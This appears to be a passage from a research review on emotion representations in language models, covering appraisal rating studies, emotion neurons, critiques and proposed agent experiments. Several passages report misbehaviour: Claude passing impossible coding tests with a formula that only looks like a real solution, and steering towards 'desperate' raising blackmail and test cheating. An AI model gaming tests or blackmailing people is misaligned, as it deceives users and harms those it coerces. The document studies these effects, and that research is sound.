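| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.61 | 1.65 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
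| Muse Glimmer 30B | 5.43 | 2.26 | 2.40 | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 | 1.87 |

The models placed different emotions about 15% further apart than people did, but their ratings within an emotion were 22% to 40% less spread out. These findings are linked because the researchers rescaled each appraisal to the same total variation, so less variation within emotions leaves more between them. The three newest models had the highest ratios of distance between emotions to spread within them, so greater general ability has not made models more like people in this respect.

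The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify the emotion from a scenario's 17 ratings. Its macro-F1, the average F1 score across the 15 emotions, was 0.26 with people's ratings and 0.63 to 0.80 with the models' ratings. Chance is 0.07. With people's ratings, the classifier mistook half of the disgust scenarios for contempt and 47% of the shame scenarios for guilt. With the models' ratings, it made these mistakes 17% and 23% of the time.

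The human result is a problem for appraisal theory as well as for basic-emotion theory. If appraisals determined the emotion, ratings on 17 of them should identify it much more often. Responsibility was especially weak at separating emotions. Emotions that differ in who is responsible were only 1.06 times as far apart in people's ratings as emotions that do not, which is within the range of chance. In the models' ratings, they were 1.11 to 1.19 times as far apart. Smith and Ellsworth had found that agency distinguished unpleasant emotions better than any other dimension, although the new comparison also includes pleasant ones.

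People and models also rated how important each appraisal is for distinguishing two emotions. The models' answers correlated with how well each appraisal distinguished the emotions in their own ratings of cases, with average rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.55. For people the correlation was 0.06, though only about five people judged each pair. The models seem to use something like a definition of each emotion, both when they describe it and when they rate a case. People may have no such definition, or may not use it when they judge a particular situation.

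### How much of the difference is noise?

Some of the spread in people's ratings comes from how the researchers collected them. Each human point averages the ratings of about 3.7 people, and a different group rated each scenario. Two guilt scenarios can therefore look different simply because different people rated them, whereas all of a model's ratings come from the same model.

The researchers first examined how the human figures depend on the number of raters. With one rater per scenario the ratio was 1.09, compared with 1.29 for all available raters. If rater errors are independent, the squared spread with $k$ raters should be

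$W_{\text{within}}^2(k) = A + \dfrac{B}{k}$

The best fit was $A = 11.17$ and $B = 8.09$. With unlimited raters, the second term would be zero, leaving a spread of $\sqrt{11.17} \approx 3.34$. The ratio would then be 1.39, still well below every model's ratio.

They then did the reverse and added random noise to the models' ratings, as large as the uncertainty in people's averages. The models' ratios fell to between 1.51 and 1.80. In all five repetitions, every model still placed emotions significantly further apart than people did. Seven models also varied significantly less than people within an emotion in all five, and QwQ 32B did in three. The classifier's scores for the models dropped to between 0.52 and 0.69, compared with 0.26 for people.

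The models' categories are therefore sharper than people's, but the difference is smaller than in the main figures. Averaged over the eight models, the gap between models and people in the ratio shrinks from 0.95 to 0.38 when the models' ratings are as noisy as people's.

Raters also disagree partly because of stable personal differences. How a participant differed from the other raters on one half of their scenarios correlated at 0.66 with how they differed on the other half. Constructionists would count these differences as part of the variation in an emotion, but the extrapolation to unlimited raters removes them along with the errors. A cleaner design would have the same people rate every scenario for an emotion, to separate personal differences from differences between situations.

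### Prompts without the emotion word

Leaving the emotion word out of the prompts reduced the models' ratios to between 1.47 and 2.01. All eight models were still significantly more categorical than people, but the average gap fell by more than half.

Another explanation for part of that fall is that, without the word, the models often interpreted the situation as evoking a different emotion. A separate model read their descriptions of how they would feel, and 47% of the time it identified an emotion other than the intended one. It never identified contempt for the scenarios written for contempt, and frustration was the most common replacement. On the scenarios that each model interpreted as intended, the ratios were 1.51 to 1.85, compared with 1.24 to 1.33 for people on the same scenarios.

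The emotion word thus explains some of the sharpness, but probably not all of it. The researchers corrected for noise and for the word separately, and each correction removed over half of the average gap. The people had also seen the word throughout. A stricter test would hide the word from everyone while matching the noise, and might find only a small difference.

### Agreement between models and the effect of training

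Models from different companies also gave similar ratings. For each emotion, the researchers measured the distance between the clouds of every pair of models, and it averaged 2.37. For comparison, they randomly divided the human participants into eight groups 300 times, and the distance between groups averaged 4.14.

Clouds with fewer points look further apart, and a group of about five people had rated only 6.6 of an emotion's scenarios on average, compared with 17.4 for a model. When the researchers reduced the models' clouds to the size of the human ones, the distance between models rose to 2.77, still far below the human figure. Models from the same company did not agree with each other significantly more than models from different companies did, so the researchers suspect that the models agree because they share training text.

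If models' emotion concepts were flexible in the way constructionists expect of people, they should change with culture. The researchers told each model to answer as someone from the United States, Mexico, Nigeria, Denmark or Japan, but the ratings did not change detectably. Telling a model it had a certain personality, such as being very disagreeable, made its categories less sharp. However, personalities usually moved the ratings further from people's, so the extra variation was not the kind that people show.

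To find out when the sharp categories arise, the researchers tested six stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose developers publish intermediate versions. They took each rating from the model's probabilities for the 11 points of the scale, because a model that has only been pretrained may not answer in the requested format. From the first stage onwards, variation within an emotion was lower than in people, but at that first stage the distance between emotions was also smaller. The distance grew most during mid-training, a phase between pretraining and post-training that used many examples of reasoning. Post-training made the model more certain of its answers but hardly changed the distances.

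The categories therefore do not seem to come from assistant training, at least in this small model. The early result is harder to interpret because a pretrained network might answer many different questions with the same number, which would produce low variation everywhere even if it had no particular concept of guilt or anger.

### Neurons and circuits for single emotions

CoRE compares ratings, so it cannot show whether an emotion has a mechanism of its own. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, looked for such mechanisms in Llama 3.1, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote about 300,000 short dialogues for them, each conveying one of Ekman's six emotions. For every artificial neuron in the feed-forward units, they counted how often it was active in the dialogues for each emotion. They scaled these rates to shares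 $p_e$ that add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

$H = -\sum_{e} p_e \ln p_e$

Suppose a neuron is active 30% of the time for anger and 2% of the time for each of the other five emotions. Its shares are 0.75 for anger and 0.05 for each other emotion, which gives an entropy of 0.96. A neuron equally active for all six emotions has the maximum entropy, 1.79. Lee and colleagues called the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy *emotion neurons*.

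This method selects 1% of the neurons in any network, so the selection is not evidence that emotion neurons exist. The important test is to switch off the selected neurons and ask the model to identify the emotion in new dialogues. In the smaller model, switching off the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96% to 37%. But switching off the happiness neurons hardly changed accuracy on happiness, and switching off the anger neurons slightly raised accuracy on anger. In the larger model, the same test hardly changed accuracy on disgust but reduced accuracy on surprise from 93% to 74%.

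Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons can take over when an emotion's own neurons are missing. That is plausible, but it means the emotion's own neurons are not the whole mechanism. In both models, anger and disgust also shared over 40% of their neurons, whereas happiness shared few with either. Disgust depended on its neurons in one model but not in a larger model of the same family, which also counts against a fixed set of basic mechanisms.

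Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) report evidence closer to what basic-emotion theory requires in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*. In three models that process speech, switching off the neurons for one emotion mainly damaged recognition of that emotion and largely spared the others. Other researchers have had less consistent results with this technique. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* that the usual ways of switching off neurons have counterintuitive effects, which makes it hard to verify what a neuron does.

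These experiments concern recognizing an emotion in someone else's words or voice, whereas *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied how a model expresses one. The researchers wrote 160 everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, and told Llama 3.2 3B to respond to each of the 480 versions with each of six emotions. For every version, they subtracted the average activation over the six responses from the activation for each response, which removes most of what the situation contributes. They then averaged the results for each emotion to get its direction.

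The activations formed a separate cluster for each emotion from layer 9 of 28 onwards. By layer 12, anger was close to disgust and sadness was close to fear. The researchers then looked for the neurons and attention heads that contributed most to each emotion's direction. Switching off two to four neurons per layer weakened the emotion sharply, and switching off 128 weakened it only slightly more. They combined the most important components across layers into what they call emotion circuits. Adjusting these circuits made the model express the intended emotion 99.65% of the time without being instructed to, compared with 91% for ordinary steering.

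The circuits control the tone of a text effectively, but they are weaker evidence that the emotions are separate. Subtracting the average over the six emotions also removes whatever anger and fear have in common, which makes them look more distinct than they are. The instruction also named the emotion, so the clusters may partly represent the order to sound angry. The experiment measured how much switching off anger's neurons weakened anger, but showing that anger has its own mechanism would also require showing that fear and sadness stayed intact.

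Even if the emotion categories separated perfectly, they would need to be compared with categories unrelated to emotion. A researcher could run the same procedure on dialogues about six sports. If switching off the tennis neurons impairs recognition of tennis but not football, separate neurons are just how the model stores categories.

### Families with movable boundaries

Researchers can also sort emotion vectors into groups without deciding in advance which emotions are basic. Hollowell used k-means to sort the 171 vectors from Gemma 2 27B into ten groups, the number Sofroniew and colleagues had used for Claude. K-means starts from random positions and repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest group, so different starting positions can give different groups.

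The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It checks, for every pair of emotions, whether both groupings put the two together or both keep them apart, and then corrects for chance:

$\text{ARI} = \dfrac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{\text{maximum agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Across 50 starting points, pairs of runs scored 0.69 on average and 0.47 at the lowest. The centres of the groups for joy, anger and fear were stable, while emotions such as "embarrassed", "restless" and "infatuated" kept changing groups. Gemma's groups scored 0.66 on average against the published groups for Claude, almost as high as two Gemma runs scored against each other. Much of the apparent difference between the two models may therefore come from the sorting method.

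The word list helps to create compact groups. It includes "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", whose vectors are nearly identical, and a region with many synonyms will look compact whatever the structure of emotions. The groups for joy, anger and fear match emotions on Ekman's list, but may therefore be weaker support for basic-emotion theory than they seem.

A group's size also affects how tightly clustered it appears. Hollowell counted how many of an emotion's ten nearest neighbours belong to its own group, and found 95% for anger and 28%, the lowest of any group, for words for fatigue. The fatigue group has just four members, so each can have at most three of its ten neighbours in the group. Its score is therefore close to the maximum of 30%, and isn't evidence that the group is loose.

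A hierarchy, in which broad groups divide into narrower ones, is another way to describe the same graded structure. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites work by Maya Okawa and colleagues (2026), who found that emotion concepts in language models form trees resembling those in some psychological theories. Such a tree is compatible with all three families of theory, because it shows which emotions are similar without explaining why. A tree of animal or furniture concepts would also have broad and narrow branches.

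### Goldenberg and Gross's argument from variability

Goldenberg and Gross use the contrast between uniform and variable emotions to argue that Anthropic's vectors are not functional emotions. (They also argue that emotions must reorganise processing, which is a separate objection.) The argument has four steps:

1. In people, the same emotion has different neural patterns in different individuals and situations.
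2. This is because people assemble an emotion anew each time, by appraising the situation.
3. Claude has one consistent vector for each emotion.
4. The vectors therefore look more like learned word meanings than like emotional states.

The first step is well supported for single brain regions but still disputed for patterns spread across the brain. It also doesn't separate emotions from word meanings as well as the argument requires. One study that Goldenberg and Gross cite for variability, *More than labels*, used only emotion words. If patterns for word meanings are also widely distributed and variable, variability cannot be the difference between knowing about fear and being afraid.

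The third step has a bigger problem. Each of Anthropic's vectors is an average over 1,200 stories, and an average is consistent by design. Suppose that anger shifts the activations by 1 unit in some direction, but that single stories scatter around this value with a standard deviation of 5. The average of 1,200 stories then has a standard error of only

$\dfrac{5}{\sqrt{1200}} \approx 0.14$

A second set of 1,200 stories of the same kind would give nearly the same vector, even though any single story might be far from it. A consistent vector is therefore almost no evidence of how much the instances vary.

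In people's CoRE ratings, for example, the average profile of each emotion was very similar in two random halves of the participants, but the profile of a single scenario was a poor indicator of its emotion. Anyone who looked only at the averages would conclude that people also have one consistent pattern per emotion.

An average can also hide differences between kinds of story. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, each write nine stories per emotion, then ran both models on both sets. In both models, the vectors from Gemma's stories matched human arousal ratings more closely. The arrangement of the vectors thus depends on how the stories express emotion, as well as on the model that processes them.

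Goldenberg and Gross could reply that the vectors also work on new texts, so the stories must have something in common. That is true, but stories that share a common element can still vary widely. The vectors don't simply detect words, either. In Hollowell's study, when a document contained the emotion word, the vector was most active on that word only 6% of the time. This finding is compatible with Goldenberg and Gross's proposal that the vectors are abstract meanings. They may well be right, but the consistency of the vectors is not a good reason to think so.

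### A measure of variation that would answer the question

To find out how much an emotion varies inside a model, a researcher needs the activations for single stories. Anthropic's design is well suited to this because it has 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic. The activation for story $i$ about emotion $e$ and topic $t$ can be written as a sum:

$h_{eti} = m + a_e + b_t + c_{et} + r_{eti}$

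Here $m$ is the overall average, $a_e$ is the emotion's constant part (its vector before any clean-up), and $b_t$ is the effect of the topic. The term $c_{et}$ is the part specific to this emotion in this context, such as how anger at a neighbour's fence differs from anger in general, beyond the effect of the topic. The term $r_{eti}$ is whatever remains, such as the effect of a single story's wording.

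Let $\sigma_a^2$ and $\sigma_c^2$ be the variances of $a_e$ and $c_{et}$, added up over all the numbers in an activation. The share of the emotion-related variation that depends on context is

$V = \dfrac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_c^2}$

A $V$ near 0 would mean one pattern per emotion, and a $V$ near 1 would mean a largely different pattern in each context. Before computing $V$, the researcher must subtract the noise that remains after averaging only 12 stories. If the context part appears to have a variance of 2.5 and single stories have a leftover variance of 6, the noise contributes 6/12 = 0.5, so $\sigma_c^2$ is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. With $\sigma_a^2 = 6$, $V$ is 2/(2 + 6) = 0.25.

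Interpreting this number requires a baseline, which the researcher could get by repeating the calculation with stories about 171 occupations on the same topics. If $V$ is the same for occupations, the variation is a general feature of how the model represents concepts in context and is not specific to emotion. A comparison with people would require brain scans or ratings for the same stories.

Constructionists would also want to know whether the context part affects what the model writes. A researcher could estimate this part from half of the stories and add it to the emotion vector when steering a new story. If it has an effect, the vector for anger at a boss should make a character resent the boss in silence, while the vector for anger at a careless driver should make the character shout. If both vectors have the same effect as the average anger vector, the context part makes no difference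 to what the model writes.

Even a high $V$ with clear effects would concern the emotions of fictional characters. Goldenberg and Gross's argument is about whether the model itself has emotions, so answering it fully would require instances from the model's own tasks, such as many different failures and threats to its goals.

### Why sharp categories do not support evolved emotions

Sharp emotion categories in language models do not confirm Ekman's theory, because natural selection did not shape the models' weights and the details of the categories do not fit the theory. If the categories reflected a few basic emotions, those emotions should stand out most. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, however, the easiest emotions to identify from the models' ratings were challenge, boredom and contempt, none of which is among Ekman's six. Sadness, which is one of the six, was among the hardest to identify.

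The comparison with people supports the same conclusion. If inherited circuits produced sharp differences in how people appraise situations, people should have sharper categories than models that lack those circuits. CoRE found that the models had sharper categories than people.

A better explanation is that writing about emotions favours typical cases. People who explain guilt usually choose an example where someone has clearly done wrong, and textbooks define guilt that way. A network that learns from many such descriptions can acquire a more uniform concept than any of the writers had. The researchers cite Chen Shani and colleagues (2026), who found that language models also compress the meanings of concepts with little emotional content, such as birds and furniture, losing nuance.

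Neither this nor the variety in people's ratings refutes basic-emotion theory. Appraisals describe how a situation looks to someone, and a single anger mechanism could respond to situations as different as a theft, a slow computer and a forgetful friend. The theory mainly predicts that the response is similar once the mechanism is active, which a questionnaire about fairness and control does not measure.

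## Applying appraisal theory to the model's own situation

The experiments on appraisal so far have nearly always studied the emotions of someone other than the model, such as Priya at her bread stall or the writer of an account. Appraisal theory can also make predictions about an assistant's own work. When the assistant's code fails, some internal state should depend on how the failure affects its goals, whether it can still do anything about the failure, and who caused it.

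These predictions are harder to test. The story states that Priya wants to sell bread, but no part of a network is labeled "goal", so the researcher has to decide what counts as one. People can say how Priya probably sees her afternoon, but they have no experience of being an assistant halfway through its token budget. There are therefore no first-hand human ratings to compare with, and the assistant's own account is weak evidence.

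### Defining an agent's appraisals

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gives an example of exact definitions of appraisals. The agents are reinforcement learners, not language models. They learn by trial and error to reach a goal in small grid worlds with hazards such as lava, and can only turn left, turn right or move forward. At every step, the program computes six appraisals from quantities it already has.

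| Appraisal | What the program computes |
|---|---|
| Motivational relevance | How close the goal is, counted in grid steps |
| Goal congruence | How close the goal is in a straight line |
| Certainty | How strongly the agent favours one action |
| Novelty | How far the action probabilities are from equal |
| Coping potential | The share of threats outside the agent's view |
| Anticipation | How well a second network predicted the latest reward |

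Certainty, for example, uses the entropy $H$ of the action probabilities, the measure by which Lee and colleagues picked out emotion neurons:

$\text{certainty} = 1 - \dfrac{H}{1 + H}$

If all three actions are equally likely, $H$ is 1.10 and certainty is 0.48. If one action has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each, $H$ is 0.39 and certainty is 0.72.

The formulas are exact, but they don't always match what the psychological terms mean. In the same example, novelty rises from 0 to 0.48 as the agent comes to favour one action, although people call a situation novel when it is unfamiliar. Coping potential depends on how many threats are in view, so an agent with an easy way out gets the same score as a cornered one. None of the six appraisals concerns responsibility.

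Prasad's control experiment is worth copying. In one world, a valuable goal lay behind a corridor lined with lava, and a goal worth 15% as much was equally far away in the open. Ordinary agents chose the valuable goal 73% of the time. Agents that lost reward whenever their coping potential was low learned to avoid it completely. Prasad then scrambled the appraisal, keeping the penalties just as large and frequent but unrelated to the agent's situation. These agents avoided the valuable goal at most 20% of the time, so the avoidance depended on the appraisal and not on penalties in general. But Prasad built the appraisal into the reward, so the result doesn't show that an agent would develop one by itself.

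### Goals, control and responsibility in a language model

A language model's goal could mean the task someone has given it, the preferences it acquired in training, or the reward that adjusted its weights. To measure preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between every pair of 64 activities and turned the choices into scores. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Reward is a less useful definition after training, because the model normally receives none while people use it.

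Whether an event is good or bad for the model can depend on how its goal is defined. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude had to write a function that adds up lists of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It found a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers, which happened to be enough to pass the tests. This is a success if the goal is to pass the tests, but a failure if the goal is to give the user a function that adds up any list. The "desperate" vector became more active as the tests failed and less active when the cheat passed, which is consistent with the goal of passing the tests. But this is a single transcript, and the text also turned cheerful when the cheat passed, which could explain the drop.

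Some studies suggest that progress towards a goal can be read from a model's activations. *The Value Axis* (2026) found a direction in Qwen3-8B that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to complete its task, and changing the activation along this direction changed the model's confidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B that predicted the agent's next action with 66% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. The probes also predicted approximately how many steps the agent would still take, which is close to Prasad's distance to the goal, except that the researchers read it from activations instead of supplying it.

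Control can be defined as the difference the agent's actions make:

$\text{control} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{best permitted action}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{no action})$

If a repair would work 80% of the time and the code never recovers without one, control is 0.8. During a power cut, control is 0. Only permitted actions count towards control, because *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which adapts appraisal to assistants that act on someone's behalf, evaluates events against the agent's mandate as well as its operational limits. An assistant may be able to repair a colleague's file but not be allowed to.

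Responsibility can be defined in a similar way, by replacing what the agent did with a correct alternative:

$\text{responsibility} = P(\text{failure} \mid \text{actual action}) - P(\text{failure} \mid \text{correct action})$

Suppose the agent mixed up two columns and the report was certain to fail, but with the right columns it would have failed 10% of the time. The agent's responsibility is 0.9. If a power cut would have ruined the report anyway, the agent's responsibility is 0. The researcher can estimate both probabilities by restarting the task from a saved point, which is impossible with an event in someone's life.

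These formulas describe the actual situation, but an appraisal is the agent's evaluation of it, which may be wrong. A researcher therefore also needs the model's estimates, obtained with a probe or by questioning a separate copy so that the questions don't affect the task.

### Emotion vectors during Claude's own tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues measured how active some of their emotion vectors were on transcripts of tasks from Claude's reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. In most of the passages where a vector was most active, Claude was playing an emotional character or reading about someone else's emotions. In a few, the vector seemed to represent the assistant's reaction to its own situation. The table shows three of these cases and one from a separate programming session.

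| Vector | Claude's situation | Possible appraisal profile |
|---|---|---|
| "Frustrated" | An interface did not respond as expected, for example by numbering a list without full stops | Goal blocked, circumstances responsible, another attempt possible |
| "Panicked" | An interface was stuck or data were contradictory, for example 21 customers in a list with a stated total of 20 | Goal at risk, low certainty, responsibility unclear |
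| "Angry" | A request was harmful, for example to design features that exploit children's brain development | Someone else responsible, standards violated, refusal possible |
| "Desperate" | Claude had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks to finish | Goal important, resources running out, little control |

The profiles in the last column are an untested interpretation, and some fit only loosely. Panic normally involves feeling little control, but Claude could recount the customers, and did. The anger better fits Zare's description of indignation, since the request violated a norm and was not a slight against Claude. "Indignant" is one of the 171 emotions, so a researcher could check whether its vector is more active than the "angry" vector during such refusals. To test the difference between frustration and panic, the researcher could explain to Claude why the customer numbers disagree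 but leave the task blocked. If certainty separates the two, the "panicked" vector should become less active and the "frustrated" vector should not.

Another problem is that the vector may be responding to the tone of Claude's words rather than to the obstacle. In one of the panic cases, for example, Claude wrote "Oh no!" when a search didn't find the user. It would be better to measure the vector's activation on the search result, before Claude has written anything about it.

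The token budget case calls for similar caution. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?* describes it as an example of a useful emotion, in which the "desperate" pattern guided Claude to work more efficiently. The transcript shows only that the vector was active while Claude wrote that it needed to be efficient. A large token count could have caused both the activation and the statement. In other tests, steering towards "desperate" raised the rate of blackmail in one scenario from 22% to 72% and made cheating on impossible coding tasks more common, while steering towards "calm" reduced both behaviors.

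An active vector also doesn't identify the emotion as Claude's own. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. The same two sets represented the emotions of Claude, the user, and characters called Person 1 and Person 2. Williams argues that the vectors therefore lack "mineness", the property that distinguishes my pain from my belief that someone is in pain. Another part of the network could still treat the assistant's emotions differently, but nobody has found one that does.

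### Short-range signals and emotional episodes

The emotion vectors track the emotion most relevant to the current phrase or the next words, whereas a person who has just received terrible news is still sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors' activity at the last token before Claude's reply correlated at 0.87 with their activity during the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with only 0.59 for their activity at the last token of the user's message.

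Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state by training a probe on dialogues in which a character expressed an emotion, hid it or talked about something else. The probe picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of new dialogues, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most contained little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues.

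Earlier parts of a conversation can still affect which emotion vectors are active. In one test, a user wrote that things had been "really hard" or "really good" in their marriage lately, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. Just before Claude's reply, the "happy" vector was more active in the good version. This is possible because attention can retrieve the remark about the marriage when it becomes relevant. An apparently continuing mood may be the same emotion recomputed many times from the conversation so far.

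This short range is awkward for basic-emotion theory, which holds that an emotion programme runs for a while once triggered. Appraisal theory can accommodate it more easily, because a model that re-evaluates the situation at each token could make similar appraisals repeatedly without storing an emotion. For constructionists, the short range is a problem only for core affect, which should always be present.

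A researcher could find out how an earlier failure affects a later task by blocking attention to the tokens that describe the failure. If the effect disappears, it depended on direct attention to those tokens. If it remains, it comes through either the activations at later positions or the words the model has written since. Replacing those words with neutral ones would distinguish between these. In either case, the effect would end with the conversation unless training had changed the weights.

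### Goldenberg and Gross's two functions of emotion

Goldenberg and Gross focus more on whether a state performs emotion's two functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising processing in response, than on whether it lasts. They grant that Claude does some of the interpreting, though they object that its vectors are too consistent, but they think it lacks the reorganisation. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the person to flee, and these changes last long enough to shape behaviour. They argue that Claude's vectors only influence the next words as any other feature of the context would.

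The network's fixed structure leaves room for changes in attention, as the formula for the weight that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ makes clear:

$a_{ij} = \dfrac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}}}$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the network computes from the activations at the two positions. Only the weights used to compute $q$ and $k$ are fixed. Adding an emotion vector to the activations can change both lists, and with them what the model attends to.

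A researcher can measure narrowing with the entropy $H$ of the attention weights, since $e^H$ is the effective number of tokens that share the attention. Four equally weighted tokens give a value of 4. If one has a weight of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, the value is 1.8. Almost any added vector will change attention somewhat, so Goldenberg and Gross's comparison with other features of the context is still useful. A "terrified" vector should narrow attention onto threats more than an equally long vector for, say, legal language does.

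A model that reasons in writing before it acts can take more or less time over a decision, because it can write fifty tokens or fifty thousand, even though Goldenberg and Gross are right that the network does the same amount of computation for each one. The "unsettled" and "hysterical" vectors were active in transcripts where Claude repeatedly rechecked its answers. Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues that provides causal evidence for a related state. They trained a small Qwen model in a maze where one symbol brought a reward and another a penalty, and found a direction in its activations that also tracked success on unrelated questions. Pushing the activations towards failure while the model solved maths problems sent it into loops of self-doubt. This changes how long the model takes, though in the opposite direction from fear, which makes people decide quickly.

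The evidence on motivation is weaker. Williams also describes a study by Ren and colleagues in which models could end a conversation by calling a function. Models left more often in the kinds of conversation that they tended to rate as making them less happy, though how strongly the two were related varied between models. Williams suggests an alternative explanation, that models learn which topics are inappropriate and this affects both their ratings and their decisions to leave. Ren and colleagues didn't change the internal state directly to test whether it made models leave.

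*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) comes closest to showing changes in several processes at once. Agents analysed tasks most systematically when the researchers induced moderately low valence and arousal. High dominance, a sense of being in control, improved their plans by about 80% compared with low dominance. The best settings for a single stage differed slightly from the best settings for the whole task. But the researchers induced these states from outside, so the study doesn't show that a setback during the task would produce them.

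Goldenberg and Gross are therefore too quick to say that language models cannot reorganise their processing, but they are right that nobody has shown the whole pattern of reorganisation. Zare similarly concludes that steering shows that emotion vectors have effects, but not that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act in a coordinated way. Williams adds that none of the main studies tested for known effects of mood in people and animals, such as a bad mood making them remember more bad events or interpret ambiguous signals pessimistically.

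### An experiment that varied control

A direct test of appraisal theory would change control or blame in an agent's own task. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) did this for control, using a design from animal research. In the original experiment, one dog could end its electric shocks by pressing a panel, while its *yoked* partner received the same shocks whatever it did. Most of the yoked dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided.

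Schulz replaced the dogs with pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B that played a game of answering A or B twice. One copy in each pair usually received a reward for answering B and then A, and seldom for anything else. The yoked copy received the same rewards regardless of its own answers. Both copies then learned a new task. In all eight pairs, the copy that had controlled its rewards improved more, by an average of 4.0 percentage points of expected reward.

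Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the yoked copies, so control had helped and its absence had done little harm. Because the copies with control had also practised different answers from the yoked copies, Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies in a pair trained on the same fixed answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers again learned faster.

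The experiment shows that control over rewards can have a lasting effect on a language model, but it measured learning, not affect. Nobody looked for emotion vectors or tested whether the copies represented their lack of control. Schulz also didn't vary blame. No published experiment appears to have varied who caused a failure in a language model's own task and then measured the model's affect.

*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) studied a lack of control in simulated people, not in the model's own situation. It had agents simulate the participants in a classic study, in which people heard unpleasant noise that some of them could not escape, and tracked six emotions. Accounts of helplessness experiments are common in the text that models learn from.

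### A proposed experiment on blame and control

The following design is a proposal that nobody has carried out. It turns the failed-code example into a real task in an isolated test system. An agent has to produce a sales report and must choose between two column layouts, either of which could be right. Its first version always fails, with the same error message. The agent then opens a log that shows the cause:

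- **Own error:** the agent chose the wrong layout.
- **Another agent's error:** the layout was right, but another agent changed it afterwards.
- **Outage:** the layout was right, but a power cut damaged the file.

The test system decides which layout is right only after the agent has chosen, so the researcher can assign each run to a condition at random. The conditions are identical until the agent reads the log, so any earlier difference between them would be noise. One disadvantage is that the agent's own error is a wrong guess, which may cause less guilt than carelessness would. A few runs with real mistakes would show how much this matters.

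In half of the runs in each condition, the agent has control, because correct repairs fix the report. Each of the other runs is yoked to a run with control, which means it repeats that run's sequence of failures and successes whatever the agent does. The report must need several repairs, because if the first repair succeeded in both runs, the agent without control would have no sign that it lacked control. With three causes, two levels of control, 40 tasks and ten runs of each combination, there would be 2,400 runs. The 40 tasks matter more than the ten repetitions, since the result should hold for more than one kind of report.

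The experiment needs a model whose activations outsiders can access, such as the two small ones that van der Ben and colleagues studied, although a larger open model would probably do better at the task itself. The researcher would record:

- **Emotion and appraisal:** the "guilty", "angry", "sad" and "hopeful" vectors, and probes for responsibility and control, just before the agent's first word after reading the log.
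- **Processing:** the effective number of tokens attended to, the length of the reasoning and the number of repairs attempted.
- **Action:** whether the agent apologises, checks its other work, complains about the other agent, asks for help or cheats.
- **Persistence:** the same measures during an unrelated task that follows.

The tone of the text is not enough, because Claude cheated more when steered towards "desperate" without sounding desperate.

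### Controls for imitation

An agent that writes an apology may only be continuing a familiar kind of text. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reviewed 43 studies and found that none of those on models trained on text had used a test to rule out this explanation. They demonstrate such a test on an earlier study, in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read a relaxation text. Three models from other developers predicted how a person's score would change after reading the same texts, and their predictions matched the size of both changes. The original result could therefore reflect either an anxiety-like state or a good continuation of the text.

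In the proposed experiment, at least two models from other developers would read the task and log and predict each measure, once for a person and once for a language model. Results that they predict correctly, such as an apology after the agent's own error, would not count as evidence of an affect-like state. Attention patterns and performance on the later task are more useful, since people have written little about them. A wrong prediction would still need explaining, because the predicting models can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the agent's state.

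The next control tests whether it matters whose failure it was. A second copy receives the same transcript with one change, a note that another agent did the work so far and that the copy has to take over. Let $G$ be the activity of the "guilty" vector after an error by the first agent, minus its activity after an error by someone else. The comparison is

$D = G_{\text{same agent}} - G_{\text{takeover}}$

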